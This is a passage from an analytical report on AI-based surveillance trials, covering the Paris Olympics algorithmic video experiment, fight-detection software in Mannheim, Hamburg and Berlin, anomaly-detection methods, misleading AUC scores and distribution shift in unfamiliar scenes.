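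New York renewed its contract for three years at about $21.8 million, against the auditors' advice to evaluate the system first. Detroit's council voted 5–4 in June 2026 to extend its contract until March 2027, according to Kurrant's *Detroit City Council Extends ShotSpotter Contract Amid Cost and Privacy Debate* (2026). Both cities could learn from Chicago. If the sensors were saving 85 people a year there, the share of gunshot victims who die should have risen by about four percentage points after September 2024 in the districts that lost them, compared with the rest of the city.

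## Crowd monitoring at the Paris Olympics

In 2024 France let police and transport companies run event-detection software on live video of large crowds, under a law passed for the purpose. Operators who received an alert could check the video at once, whereas Chicago's officers had only a sound and a location. The software raised tens of thousands of alerts that year, but very few led anyone to intervene.

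### What the 2023 law allowed

Nice, Marseille and other French cities had bought software for analysing street video before any law dealt with it. The CNIL argued in July 2022 that only parliament could authorise such systems, because they change the nature of street surveillance as well as its extent. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Olympic and Paralympic Games then created a trial to run until 31 March 2025. Its only purpose was to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. Police, fire services and the security staff of the two big transport companies could use such software to analyse live video from the venues, their surroundings and the public transport serving them.

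A decree of August 2023 lists the eight events that the software may flag:

- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle going against the usual direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive zone (an intrusion)
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement, such as a sudden rush
- too many people in one place (density)
- the start of a fire

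The law bans facial recognition, all other biometric identification, and linking the software to other databases of personal data. An alert may only draw an operator's attention to one of the eight events. It cannot by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about a person, and people must always remain in control of the system. The prefect, who represents the state locally, must authorise each use, for at most a month at a time, and the operators must inform the public. The Constitutional Council upheld the article on the condition that prefects end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply.

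Parliament also required an evaluation. The evaluation committee, led by Christian Vigouroux, had 13 seats for outsiders, including four members of parliament and two experts chosen by the CNIL, and ten for the services that used or oversaw the software. Both groups approved the findings on accuracy, so the police and the transport companies helped judge a tool they wanted to keep. Even so, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) lists many of the tool's errors.

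### Four users and one main supplier

The interior ministry bought the software through a national tender. France's metrology laboratory tested five competing products on footage the ministry had made for the purpose, and quality counted for 60 percent of the score and price for 40. Wintics supplied the Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP, while Videtics supplied the city of Cannes. A third winner, ChapsVision, had no customers because no one in its area of the country took part. The results therefore mostly concern Wintics's product.

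Between April and December 2024, the four users ran the software at about 30 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The whole trial cost about €0.9 million, according to *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a report by two senators on how the law had worked.

The Paris police mostly used temporary cameras connected to the mobile phone network. During the Olympics they monitored 13 sites, usually with fewer than ten cameras each, and looked for only one to three kinds of event. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue east of Paris, the cameras covered an area across the river that was closed to the public.

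SNCF and RATP used cameras they already had. SNCF has 11,000 in the stations of the Paris region and RATP has more than 14,000 on its network, but each company analysed footage from at most 300 at a time. Both looked for intrusions, crowd density and movement, and abandoned objects. RATP changed its selection every two or three days to follow the competition schedule, and used 830 cameras in total over the Olympics. Cannes used 17 of its 997 cameras, first at the film festival in May and later at a music awards show, a marathon and the Christmas market.

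### Setting up each camera

Staff have to configure the software separately for each camera. They choose the events to detect, draw the zone of the image to monitor, and set thresholds such as the number of people per square metre. They then run the software on live video without acting on its alerts, and adjust the zones and thresholds until the number of false alerts is tolerable. An interior ministry official had to supervise this process.

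A zone drawn on a flat image can't separate things at different depths. When someone stands on a platform, their head and torso may cover the part of the image that shows the track, and the software then reports an intrusion. At SNCF's stations, passengers stepping on and off trains set off the same kind of alert. A smaller zone reduces these errors but may miss a person sitting on the platform edge, who is in danger.

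The zone is also fixed in the image, so it covers a different piece of ground if an officer turns the camera or zooms in, or if a maintenance worker knocks it. The software then raises many false alerts and misses events in the original place until someone sets the camera up again. The operators therefore used fixed cameras, or movable ones that they could lock. This is a drawback for the police, because officers can no longer steer a camera that runs the software towards whatever interests them.

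No single camera height suits all eight events. Operators like to mount cameras high to protect them from theft and damage, but this makes people and objects look small. The police cameras were so high that the software had trouble counting people who stood close together. In Cannes, weapon detection improved after the city chose lower cameras. Low cameras also worked very well for detecting intrusions in good light. They are worse for measuring crowd density, because a camera close to a packed crowd does not show whole bodies.

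Conditions also changed after set-up. Users had adjusted their cameras in fine weather, so when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics, they had to switch some cameras off for a while. At the Gare du Nord, the software reported puddles and newly installed furniture as abandoned objects. This is a milder form of the distribution shift that occurred when Rashidi tried a detector on scenes it had not been trained on.

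More set-up time helped a lot. SNCF spent nearly two weeks on its first set-ups and RATP spent ten days before the Olympics, while Cannes had four days before its festival. During SNCF's set-up phase, 437 of the software's 662 alerts were false, a precision of 34 percent. In the operational phase, precision for intrusions and objects together was 57 percent, although the mix of events may have differed. At the Cannes marathon, the direction-of-travel detector was set the wrong way round, and the supplier corrected it only after the race.

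The law made long preparation difficult because it let operators use the software only for particular events, most of which lasted two or three days. The ministry had also ruled out software that keeps learning from the video it analyses, so any improvement on site had to come mainly from people choosing better cameras, zones and thresholds.

### What the alerts were worth

The table gives the committee's counts by event. In the French reports, the percentage of "false positives" is the share of alerts that were false, or one minus precision. The false-positive rate is unknown because nobody counted the harmless situations that raised no alert.

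| Event | User and period | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,222 | 324 | 79% |
| Intrusion | SNCF, 56 days of operation | 660 | 233 | 74% |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 100% |
| Density | Paris police, Paralympics | 359 | 42 | 90% |
| Density | RATP, Olympics | 305 | 41 | 88% |
| Density | SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 0 | 100% |
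| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 42 | 151 | 22% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, 56 days of operation | 206 | 423 | 33% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 4 | 3 | 57% |

The police kept no such statistics during the Olympics, on the grounds that officers were not yet familiar enough with the software.

The committee considered the software broadly satisfactory for intrusions, direction of travel and density, but at Vaires-sur-Marne, branches moving in the wind, animals and insects set off intrusion alerts. An alert could also be correct but useless, as when the software detected a maintenance worker who was supposed to be on the tracks. RATP judged only 11 of its 1,546 intrusion alerts relevant to its work, along with 1 of 346 density alerts and 2 of 193 object alerts. By that measure, precision was about 1 percent or less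 for all three, and the detector with the most errors did no worse than the others.

The committee's report is inconsistent about crowd movements, listing them in one passage among the events detected satisfactorily and calling the results uncertain in the next. The alert counts better support the judgment that the results are uncertain. RATP set the speed threshold for alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics, after a single one at an earlier Taylor Swift concert. SNCF received two in the entire trial, and Cannes received none at its festival. An absence of alerts could mean that there were no surges or that the software missed them.

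The software's results on abandoned objects were uneven at best. It reported benches, signs, bins and buckets as abandoned objects. It sometimes failed to detect a bag's owner who was sitting down or wore clothes the colour of the wall, and it could overlook an abandoned bag because a stranger stood next to it. The committee thought it more serious that the software also reported people who sat still, especially homeless people, as objects. Nobody appears to have used the software to target homeless people, but security staff who check every such alert will look at them more often than at other passengers.

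Of SNCF's 270 object alerts during the Olympics, 168 were false and 81 concerned cleaning equipment and the like, which left 21 worth checking. SNCF reports that more than 80 percent of all its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, but its other figures contradict this if it counted errors the same way throughout. Across the whole operational phase, 233 of 893 intrusion alerts were false. Only 179 of the 893 came from outside the Olympics, so at least 54 of the false ones came during the Olympics. Adding the 168 false object alerts gives at least 222 false alerts out of 989, so at most 78 percent can have been correct.

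Only Cannes tested weapon detection, because Wintics did not think its own software was good enough. At the film festival, the Videtics software raised alerts for outstretched arms and a person scratching their nose, and missed some of the guns that police officers wore close to the body. At the Christmas market, it detected patrolling soldiers' rifles and children's toy guns, but still raised alerts for bag straps and pushchairs. The city gave no counts of true and false weapon alerts.

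Results were very unsatisfactory for two events, fires and people on the ground after a fall. Both products mistook headlights, flashing emergency lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise for fire. The police reported four true alerts out of seven, too few to outweigh these errors. In Cannes, the software reported the pavement as a person who had fallen. The Paris police abandoned fall detection during the set-up phase because the software confused people with any object of similar size.

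### Why density is easier than a surge or a fall

Density can be read from a single image. The software counts the people in a zone, and someone has measured the ground area of that zone during the set-up:

density = number of people / area in square metres

Suppose a zone measures 10 square metres and the alert threshold is 5 people per square metre, a level some operators used. The alert should come at 50 people. If the software misses one person in ten, the alert comes at 56. That is a little late but still useful, because crowds often take minutes to build up and the software keeps updating the count. But the software misses more people when they block one another from view. If it misses three in ten, the alert comes only at 72 people, or about 7 per square metre, which is dangerously crowded.

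Dense crowds are also common around stadiums and stations on event days, so even a mediocre detector gets good precision there. This may explain part of the 90 percent in the police figures.

To detect a surge, the software has to follow people from one image to the next, estimate their speed and direction, and decide whether the pattern is abnormal. Images sent over a mobile connection may arrive too slowly for this to work. SNCF also found it difficult to define a rapid gathering or dispersal, and its software issued a crowd-movement alert when an ordinary group walked in the same direction. A low speed threshold would trigger alerts for many arriving trains, while RATP's high threshold produced none. Speed is also an imperfect sign of danger, since people in a very dense crowd can be crushed while hardly moving.

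A fall takes about a second, and afterwards the software has to distinguish the fallen person from someone who lay down on purpose or from a large bag. Other people may hide the fallen person completely, and this is most likely in the crowds where a fall is dangerous. Developers also have fewer real examples of falls and surges to train on than of people standing around. Videos of actors falling can help, but they do not show what a real fall looks like from a particular camera in poor weather or light.

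### How operators handled the alerts

RATP put the software's operators in a separate room because its security post had no space for more screens. The operators checked alerts first, looking at neighbouring cameras and working in pairs when they were unsure. If an event seemed likely, they told the security post what kind it was and which camera had picked it up, and staff there decided whether to send a team. Of RATP's 2,085 Olympic alerts in the table, 14, or 0.7 percent, reached the security post. The share of alerts that warranted a message to police in Baltimore County was as small.

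The main difference from Kenwood is the order of these steps. A principal there could pass on an alert that the reviewers had already cancelled, whereas at RATP an alert that the operators rejected never reached the people who could send a patrol.

SNCF's eight operators received alerts in the video system they used every day. Each alert gave the camera, the time and the type of event, but did not mark the person or object that had caused it. Neither supplier's product could do this during live operation, so the operators had to find the cause themselves, using other cameras if necessary. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the image without influence from the software.

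SNCF's preference makes sense as a guard against automation bias, but the protection is partial, because an operator who knows that the software has reported an abandoned object will still look for one. The method also has a drawback. Staff told the committee that finding the cause of an alert was not always easy, and an operator who cannot see why an alert was false learns less from it. The trial could have compared the two methods but did not.

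The Paris police had to assign an officer to the alerts full time. The officer worked with three different interfaces, heard no sound when an alert arrived and kept the legally required log by hand in a spreadsheet. One officer told the committee during the Olympics that the software was "maybe the future, not the present".

Cannes had the worst experience. Its software raised 37,194 alarms during the 13 days of the film festival, or about two a minute around the clock, with one municipal police officer on each shift. The officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none of those required anyone to check in person. Staff called the work discouraging. For the later events, the city raised the thresholds and let the officer do other tasks at the same screens, and the same staff became much more positive about the work.

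### The few interventions

The committee attributes one intervention by the Paris police to the software, in response to an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. The police report that 55 alerts during the Paralympics were useful and let their control room take some action. This is a much looser measure than counting interventions, since an action need not involve sending an officer.

SNCF reports seven interventions, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object at the Gare du Nord, where staff set up a security perimeter and brought in a dog team. In one intrusion, an operator saw a person in a closed tunnel after an alert, and railway security officers issued a formal report for the offence. In another, the software detected someone on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. Station security responded, and national police officers caught the person further on. The person had crawled under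 a train's power car, according to SNCF, so the alert may have prevented a death.

RATP counts 62 "interventions" over the whole trial, but these are alerts that reached its security post for a further check, and staff went to the scene for only some of them. In Cannes, municipal officers responded to a weapon alert at a funfair stall in the Christmas market and found a blunt Japanese sword that someone had won as a prize.

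So police did act on alerts, and at least one person was caught as a result. But officers did not confront an innocent person at gunpoint in any of these cases, and the trial was very unlikely to produce such a case. Only one city's municipal police tested weapon detection, on 17 cameras, with an officer watching the screen. The trial therefore cannot show what French officers would do if they received a false report of a gun over the radio, which is the step that went wrong at Kenwood.

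It also did not measure how many events the software missed. Counting them requires someone to watch the same video without the software, which the users rarely did. SNCF reviewed its incident reports and found no missed event on the cameras concerned. But when crowding caused difficulties at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras SNCF had set up to monitor density had a view of it. The same gap occurred at Antioch High School, where the gun never came into the software's view. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols in the closed area during one of the committee's visits. The police checked for other patrols only because the committee asked, and found that the software had missed none.

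The committee had wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or walking into a closed zone, to see whether an alert followed. RATP considered testing crowd movements in a closed station with its own employees, but gave up because it was unsure whether the law allowed this. This uncertainty is odd, because the law allowed RATP to run the software on thousands of passengers at a concert, and a harmless exercise with its own staff would have been far more informative.

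Future researchers may struggle to find out how often alerts lead to police action. The formal report on the person in the SNCF tunnel named the operator who saw the offence, but not the software that had shown the operator where to look. SNCF reasons that a human made the observation. This omission fits the rule that an alert alone cannot justify a decision, but it also hides the alert from the person concerned and from any court.

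### Who wanted to continue

Laurent Nuñez, then the Paris police prefect, told a parliamentary committee in September 2024 that he strongly favoured renewing the trial. His force had hardly used the software during the Olympics and had no statistics from them. The prefecture later told the evaluation committee that the software performed well for intrusions, density, direction of travel and crowd movements. Two alerts, the only evidence on crowd movements, are too few to support that last claim.

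The prefecture's better argument is that Paris was full of police, soldiers and security guards, who would have noticed a dangerous crowd without any software. SNCF left the software out of stations near the Stade de France for this reason, and out of others where nobody could have arrived in time. The Comité d'évaluation similarly concluded that the software helps most where there are too few officers to watch an area but enough to respond, as at Vaires-sur-Marne. This is plausible, but it means that the Games could hardly have produced evidence against the software, because any interventions that followed alerts would count in its favor and a lack of them could be explained by the number of police.

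The prefecture also wants to deploy the software quickly, outside planned events. It cites a case during the Olympics when fibre-optic cables were damaged several nights in a row. Officers considered using intrusion detection, but the authorisation and public notices would have taken too long. Someone then looked through the ordinary video and found that a marten had caused the damage. The case illustrates the delay, but it also suggests that the police could manage without the software.

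The committee called the operational benefit limited but real. It found that the trial, as the users ran it, did not violate civil liberties, and it left politicians to decide whether to continue it. Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and proposed a longer trial with better training and public information.

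The CNIL accepted that parliament could allow a trial, but has long warned that trials can get people used to intrusive surveillance. It carried out six checks during the Olympic and Paralympic Games and three afterwards. It was still processing them in February 2025, but had told the senators that the uses it saw generally kept to the events the law allows.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, opposes the technology altogether. It told the committee that the Games were a pretext for introducing it and that the software may process biometric data, such as a person's silhouette. The committee disagreed that the data were biometric, because the legal definition covers only data that allow a person to be uniquely identified, and this software does not identify anyone. But after an alert, an operator can follow a person by eye from camera to camera, which the committee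 accepted as ordinary video surveillance. The ban on biometric identification therefore restricts the software more than it restricts what happens to a person after an alert.

Public opinion gives some support to both sides. In a survey of 1,005 people that the committee commissioned in December 2024, 81 percent favoured cameras that use AI to spot risky situations without recognising anyone, but 62 percent expected such cameras to make general surveillance commonplace. When asked about public safety priorities, 38 percent named more police on the street and 18 percent named video with AI.

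### From the Games to 2030

Parliament extended the trial to 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that Article 50 of the 2026 RIPOST law then extended it to 2030. The Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of that law in the summer. The interior minister behind the law was Nuñez, the former prefect.

The trial had covered only events and the transport that served them. The new law also allows the software to watch the surroundings of buildings and other places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. Each authorisation can last three months instead of one, and prefects can renew it for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net expects this to make the software almost permanent in some places. Its concern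 has some basis, since prefects had already found the required level of risk at Taylor Swift concerts, a music awards show and football matches. The law's reach will depend on a ministerial list of places, which was still unknown when the association wrote in September 2026.

Longer use in fixed places would solve some of the trial's technical problems. Staff could adjust cameras over weeks and in different weather, and the software would run on ordinary days with the usual number of police. Longer use would also allow a fair test, which would run the software in some stations but not in similar ones and compare how quickly staff discover real incidents in each. The association did not know whether the evaluation committee would continue its work, or which companies would supply the software.

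## Behaviour recognition in Mannheim and Hamburg, and detectors in unfamiliar scenes

French law allowed software to report eight kinds of event, but fights were not among them. German police have tried to detect fights since December 2018, when the force in Mannheim connected street cameras to software from Fraunhofer IOSB, a research institute in Karlsruhe. Hamburg police began a trial of the same software in 2023. Neither force has published how many fights the software found and how many it missed.

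### From a video image to a stick figure

The software finds each person in the image, marks joints such as elbows and knees, and connects them into a stick figure. It then compares the figure's movement over time with movements it has learned from examples. Schwarzbeck (2025) reports in *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen* that Mannheim police want it to recognise punches, kicks, shoves and chokeholds. They also want it to recognise ordinary movements, including walking, running, dancing, sitting and hugging. These serve as a contrast, since without examples of hugs the software will struggle to tell a hug from a chokehold.

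When a movement resembles an attack, an alarm sounds in the police control centre. A window shows the scene inside a yellow rectangle, beside the live camera picture, and an officer decides whether to send a patrol. The French railway operators, by contrast, had to find the cause of each alert themselves.

Markus Müller, who leads the project for Fraunhofer, told a committee of Berlin's state parliament in June 2026 that the system makes no decisions, and compared it to a colleague who taps an officer on the shoulder (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll*, 2026). He said his team trains the network to recognise kicking, hitting and strangling, and he doubted that anyone could define "atypical" movement. The system is therefore an event detector, although politicians often describe it as a way to spot conspicuous behaviour. Müller said it would not react to a man walking through a shopping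 street with a rifle at his shoulder.

Fraunhofer wants to add that posture next. Müller argued that detecting it could have saved two lives in Halle, where a gunman attacked a synagogue in 2019. But the boy in Oviedo held his clarinet in much the same position. A stick figure doesn't show what a person is holding, so a detector that relied on posture alone would have less information than the reviewers who mistook the clarinet for a rifle. Fraunhofer also wants to detect weapons, which might help.

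Stick figures hide skin colour and clothing from the part of the software that judges movement, so it cannot learn to associate either with violence. However, the part that finds the joints uses the original picture and may work less well for some people than for others. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, also told the hearing that stick figures are not anonymous, because their time stamps link them to the video.

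### Eight years in Mannheim

In May 2019, someone asked the Mannheim police how often the algorithm had recognised conspicuous behaviour. Polizeipräsidium Mannheim (2019), the city's police headquarters, replied that the software did not yet produce alerts. The developers needed footage of violence to train it, but hardly any was publicly available, so in 2020 officers filmed 136 scripted scenes.

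By late 2023 the software was producing alerts, but the project used them only for development and kept no standard log of them, according to the interior ministry's reply in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (2023). The ministry called the whole system's results very reliable and robust, but also said it had no experience of the software in real operation. It is hard to see how the ministry could judge reliability without that experience.

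According to the same reply, officers watching the ordinary screens noticed 552 incidents relevant to police in the first ten months of 2023, and patrols intervened at once in 334 of them. If the project had logged the software's alerts on the same cameras, it could have counted how many of the fights among those incidents the software also flagged. That would have given a rough estimate of the software's sensitivity with almost no extra work.

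In 2025 Mannheim was also testing a "black monitor", which stays dark until the software detects something, alongside the ordinary screens. The ministry describes it in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (2025). A dark screen protects passers-by from being watched for no reason. But if it replaced the ordinary screens, officers could no longer notice a fight that the software missed, so the lack of a sensitivity figure would matter more.

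By August 2026 the software was analysing video from 59 of the city's 72 cameras. Officers had staged about 2,000 scenes and planned 10,000. In *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah*, a commentary on the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Kurz (2026) reports asking the police how many alerts the software raised in 2025 and how well it copes with changing light and partly hidden people. The police did not answer either question or explain the 17 movement patterns they look for.

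The police have given only one error figure, a daily error rate "in the lower two-digit range". Kurz takes it to be a percentage, which would mean that perhaps one or two alerts in ten were false, a very good result. If it is a count, there were ten or more false alerts a day, and precision could be almost anything.

Müller told AlgorithmWatch, in *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*, that officers at first switched off the software's analysis because it flagged so many movements. Later it reported hugs as strangling. He did not think this was necessarily a problem, since a stranger's hug from behind may be unwelcome and police should take a look. Some hugs are unwelcome, but if an alert about a hug counts as justified, it is very hard to define a false alert.

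The project was supposed to last five years. The ministry extended it by three, to November 2026, and promised an evaluation with scientific involvement in early 2027. Müller blamed much of the delay on the pandemic, when his staff could not enter the police building to update the software.

### The test on Hansaplatz

Hamburg tried the software on four cameras at Hansaplatz, a square near the main station where many homeless people spend their time. The Baden-Württemberg ministry said the aim was to find out whether models trained in Mannheim would work elsewhere without further training, which made the test a rare field trial of distribution shift.

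The software raised about 1,400 alerts in three months of operation. Eleven concerned something relevant to police, including one suspected crime. If only those eleven count as true, precision was 0.8 percent, close to the share of alerts that warranted a call to police in Baltimore County. Philipp Knopp, a researcher at Chemnitz University of Technology who studied the test, told the Berlin hearing that Hamburg police themselves do not consider the numbers very valid.

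There were about 15 alerts a day, or one every hour and a half, which an officer can easily check. But if each of the 59 connected cameras in Mannheim produced alerts at the same rate, there would be more than 220 a day, or one every six or seven minutes.

Senior officers told Knopp's team that the software had flagged embraces as possible strangling. It had also raised alerts for children kicking footballs, people with prams and people lying on the ground. According to the interviews, people dangling their legs while sitting could also trigger an alert. The police did not let the researchers sit with the officers who handled the alerts, so the researchers could not observe how those officers decided what to ignore.

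Some of the other 1,389 or so alerts were not software errors. Officers sorted alerts into police-relevant, irrelevant and "technically relevant". A kick aimed at a ball might count as technically relevant, because the software recognised the movement correctly. Knopp recommended that future tests define these categories properly. The test could not show how much accuracy the software had lost in the move from Mannheim, because there was no Mannheim figure for comparison.

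Hamburg's interior authority considered the test a success. Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg* reports that a spokesperson told the German Press Agency that the added value, meaning early detection and rapid intervention, "can be considered a given". Eleven incidents in three months is about one every eight days. The public figures do not show how many of these would have been noticed anyway by officers watching the ordinary screens.

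### Where the method has spread

Mannheim's contract with Fraunhofer allows it to pass the software to any state police force in Germany. Hamburg restarted its trial in September 2025, after a change in the law let the police train the software on local footage. Hesse has also passed a law that permits the technology, and Baden-Württemberg has chosen Heidelberg as its next test site. Bremen is testing behaviour recognition in trams.

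Berlin changed its police law in December 2025. Around late October 2026, software began analysing video from 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy junction with a reputation for drug dealing (Schwarzbeck, 2026, *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*). Berlin bought the system from the company adesso. The developers trained it on AI-generated videos of violence and are adding data from people under surveillance (Schwarzbeck, 2026, *Für die Überwachungs-KI gibt es nie genug Gewalt*).

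Berlin's law forbids software from triggering police action by itself, and the police plan to evaluate the system themselves. The police president, Barbara Slowik Meisel, told the hearing that they would have to reconsider if 99.9 percent of the reports proved false. She did not say whether Hamburg's rate of about 99.2 percent would be low enough.

Hamburg's underground operator, Hochbahn, has tested different software at the Barmbek and Baumwall stations. It is meant to detect a person on the track, a person lying down, a fight, an overcrowded platform and an empty one. In April 2026 the city government reported a detection rate of 100 percent and no false positives for crowded and empty platforms. *Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras* (Kurz, 2026) reports that a Hochbahn manager told members of the city parliament in October that some of the zeros were times rather than percentages,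 giving the period over which the software recognised that a platform was empty. The government never gave the number of cases, and there will be no final report on the first phase. Hochbahn still plans to add the Landungsbrücken station early in 2027.

### How software learns what is unusual

Politicians often want software to detect more than a fixed list of blows. Marx told the hearing that one example given in Berlin was "dangerous wandering around without cause", and asked how software could distinguish this from waiting for a bus. An event detector has to be trained on examples of the event, and nobody can film everything that might be dangerous. Researchers have developed anomaly detectors to get around this problem, mostly using three approaches.

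The oldest way uses only normal footage. Rashidi's detector, described earlier, compares each new frame with stored normal frames. Wen Liu and colleagues (2018) instead trained a network to predict the next frame from the previous few. For each frame they then computed

error = average over all pixels of (actual value − predicted value)²

The network predicts people walking quite well because it was trained on many examples of them. If a cyclist appears, the prediction error rises and the frame receives a high anomaly score. A shadow or a sudden change of light can also raise the error.

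A second method uses loosely labelled clips. Waqas Sultani, Chen Chen and Mubarak Shah (2018) collected 1,900 surveillance videos, 128 hours in total, and labelled each one only as normal or as containing something like a robbery or an assault. They did not mark when it happened. They cut each video into 32 segments and trained a network on pairs of one abnormal and one normal video, with this penalty at its core:

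penalty = max(0, 1 − highest score in the abnormal video + highest score in the normal video)

The penalty is zero when the abnormal video's highest segment score is at least one point above the normal video's. The network thus gradually learns which segment contains the robbery, even though nobody has labelled it. It may also learn irrelevant features that the abnormal videos share, such as poor picture quality or a shop interior.

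More recent systems describe the scene in words. Luca Zanella and colleagues (2024) used one model to write captions for the video and a language model to rate how suspicious the described events are. Without training on the Sultani videos, the system scored 80 percent on them, compared with 75 percent for Sultani's own network. In 2025, Muchao Ye and colleagues used a model to find useful questions to ask about each clip, and reached about 87 percent. Such models can also take into account context from an operator, for example that the camera shows a playground or that today is a dress-up day. But if a model gives a fluent explanation for every alert, its mistakes may also be more convincing to the reviewer.

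### How a score of 95 percent can mean 5,000 false alerts a day

These scores are areas under a curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of anomalous frames the detector catches against the share of normal frames it flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect detector gives 100.

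Marx supplied numbers for an example. He assumed that at least 100,000 people a day cross Berlin's Alexanderplatz, with perhaps 100 to 1,000 real incidents among them, and cited press reports that the police wanted at most one alert in four to be false. Suppose that there are 100,000 scenes, 100 of them real incidents, and two detectors that both have an AUC of 95 percent:

- **Detector A** gives 5 percent of the harmless scenes a higher score than any real incident, and ranks all the other harmless scenes below the incidents. To catch even one incident, it must also flag that 5 percent, which is about 5,000 false alerts a day, or one every 17 seconds.
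- **Detector B** gives 5 of the 100 incidents a lower score than any harmless scene, and ranks the other 95 above them all. It can catch 95 incidents without a single false alert.

Both detectors have the same AUC, but one is useless and the other is nearly perfect. Real detectors seem to be closer to A. If the scores of harmless and violent scenes follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 95 percent that catches 80 of the incidents also flags about 6,900 harmless scenes. To meet the police target while still catching 80 incidents, it could flag only about 27 harmless scenes, or one in 3,700.

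An AUC doesn't show this because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no control room could tolerate. It is also unaffected by how rare incidents are. Nearly half of the videos in Sultani's test set contain an anomaly, so a buyer who expects a street to resemble the test set will greatly overestimate the number of true alerts. The score counts frames, while police respond to incidents. A detector can catch most frames of one long fight, miss three short ones, and still get a good score.

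For these reasons, Marx asked for the number of scenes observed, alerts that should have been raised, alerts that were raised and incidents missed. None of the German trials has published all four figures.

### Three things that change on the street

A detector can fail in a new place because the picture looks different, because the event is more or less common, or because the same movement means something else. Each problem needs a different remedy.

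The first is a change in appearance. On the first cold day of winter, people at Hansaplatz put on thick coats and open umbrellas, and the software has trouble finding their elbows, so its stick figures are wrong or incomplete, even though what counts as a fight has not changed. The puddles that the French software reported as abandoned objects are another example.

The second is a change in how often the events occur, which affects precision even if the software works as before. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of fights and flags one in 1,000 harmless scenes, and the camera sees 100,000 scenes a day. On the day of a football derby with 50 fights, it raises 40 true alerts and about 100 false ones, a precision of 29 percent. On a Tuesday with one fight, it still raises about 100 false alerts, and precision falls to 0.8 percent. An officer who learned to trust the software on derby days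 would trust it too much on Tuesday.

The third is a change in meaning. Someone lying on a station platform may have collapsed, while someone lying on a mattress at Kottbusser Tor may have gone to bed. The movement and the picture can be almost identical. Schwarzbeck shows a man standing by his mattress there and points out that the software has to register him as soon as he lies down again. Software that reports people on the ground will therefore repeatedly report homeless people, however accurately it works.

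Stick figures help with some changes in appearance, such as the colour of clothes, but not with changes in frequency. They make changes in meaning harder to handle because they remove the ball, the smile and the child's age, which would show an observer that a kick is part of a game. The officer at the screen has to get these details from the live picture in the window.

### What tests in unfamiliar scenes have found

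In laboratory tests, more varied footage makes detection harder. Liu and colleagues reached an AUC of 95 percent on footage of one pedestrian walkway but 73 percent on a university campus with 13 scenes, where the anomalies were also more varied. Congqi Cao and colleagues (2023) filmed 43 scenes and included events such as cycling, which is normal on a road but abnormal on a footpath. Their best method reached an AUC of 68 percent.

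In those tests, the software had been trained on normal footage from the same scenes. The performance of Rashidi's simple detector fell to about chance in scenes it had not been trained on, though better detectors may drop less.

Tests on wildlife cameras measure the effect of switching cameras more cleanly. In a 2021 benchmark, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained software to name the animals in photographs from fixed cameras. On a 0-to-100 scale that weights rare and common species equally, it scored 47 on new photographs from the same cameras and 31 on photographs from other cameras. The software looked for the same species in both cases, although some were more common at some cameras. A street camera in another city also films a different scene, where some behaviours are more or less common, and people there behave differently too.

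Field trials with live cameras have mostly measured other things, such as speed. Shanle Yao and colleagues connected a system that analyses body poses, like the one in Mannheim, to 16 existing security cameras and ran it for 21 hours. After detecting unusual behaviour, it took about 27 seconds on average to notify a user. That is fast enough to be useful, but 21 hours is too short to measure how often the system catches rare events. Hamburg's 1,400 alerts over three months are still more informative about error, although the police themselves doubt the figures.

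### Retraining, monitoring and abstaining

The obvious remedy is to retrain the software in the place where it will be used. Hamburg's new law allows this, while the French rules largely ruled it out. Retraining should help with changes in appearance, because the software learns from images of the square itself in its usual weather. It can also teach the software that people there often sit with their legs dangling.

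Retraining depends on good labels, though. Berlin's chief digital officer, Oliver Türpe, told the hearing that officers will mark each alert as relevant or not, and that probably only those scenes will be used for training. The system would then learn from its false alerts but not from the fights it missed, because a missed fight produces no alert to mark. Over time it could raise fewer alerts and miss more fights, and officers would notice only the drop in alerts. To correct for this, the police would need to have someone review a random sample of footage the software did not flag and add it to the training data, or add incidents reported through emergency calls.

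Staged and AI-generated scenes supply examples of violence, but they also introduce a distribution shift. Officers acting out a scripted fight probably take turns, stay in view and avoid hurting each other. Mannheim has increased its scenes from 136 to 2,000 but has not shown that the additional scenes improved detection of real fights. It could test this by keeping real incidents out of the training data and checking how many the software detects after each round of new scenes.

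Retraining also burdens the people on the square, because the police must keep footage of passers-by for longer. Many of these people have nowhere else to go. A social worker told Knopp's team that at such places "something is permanently being trained".

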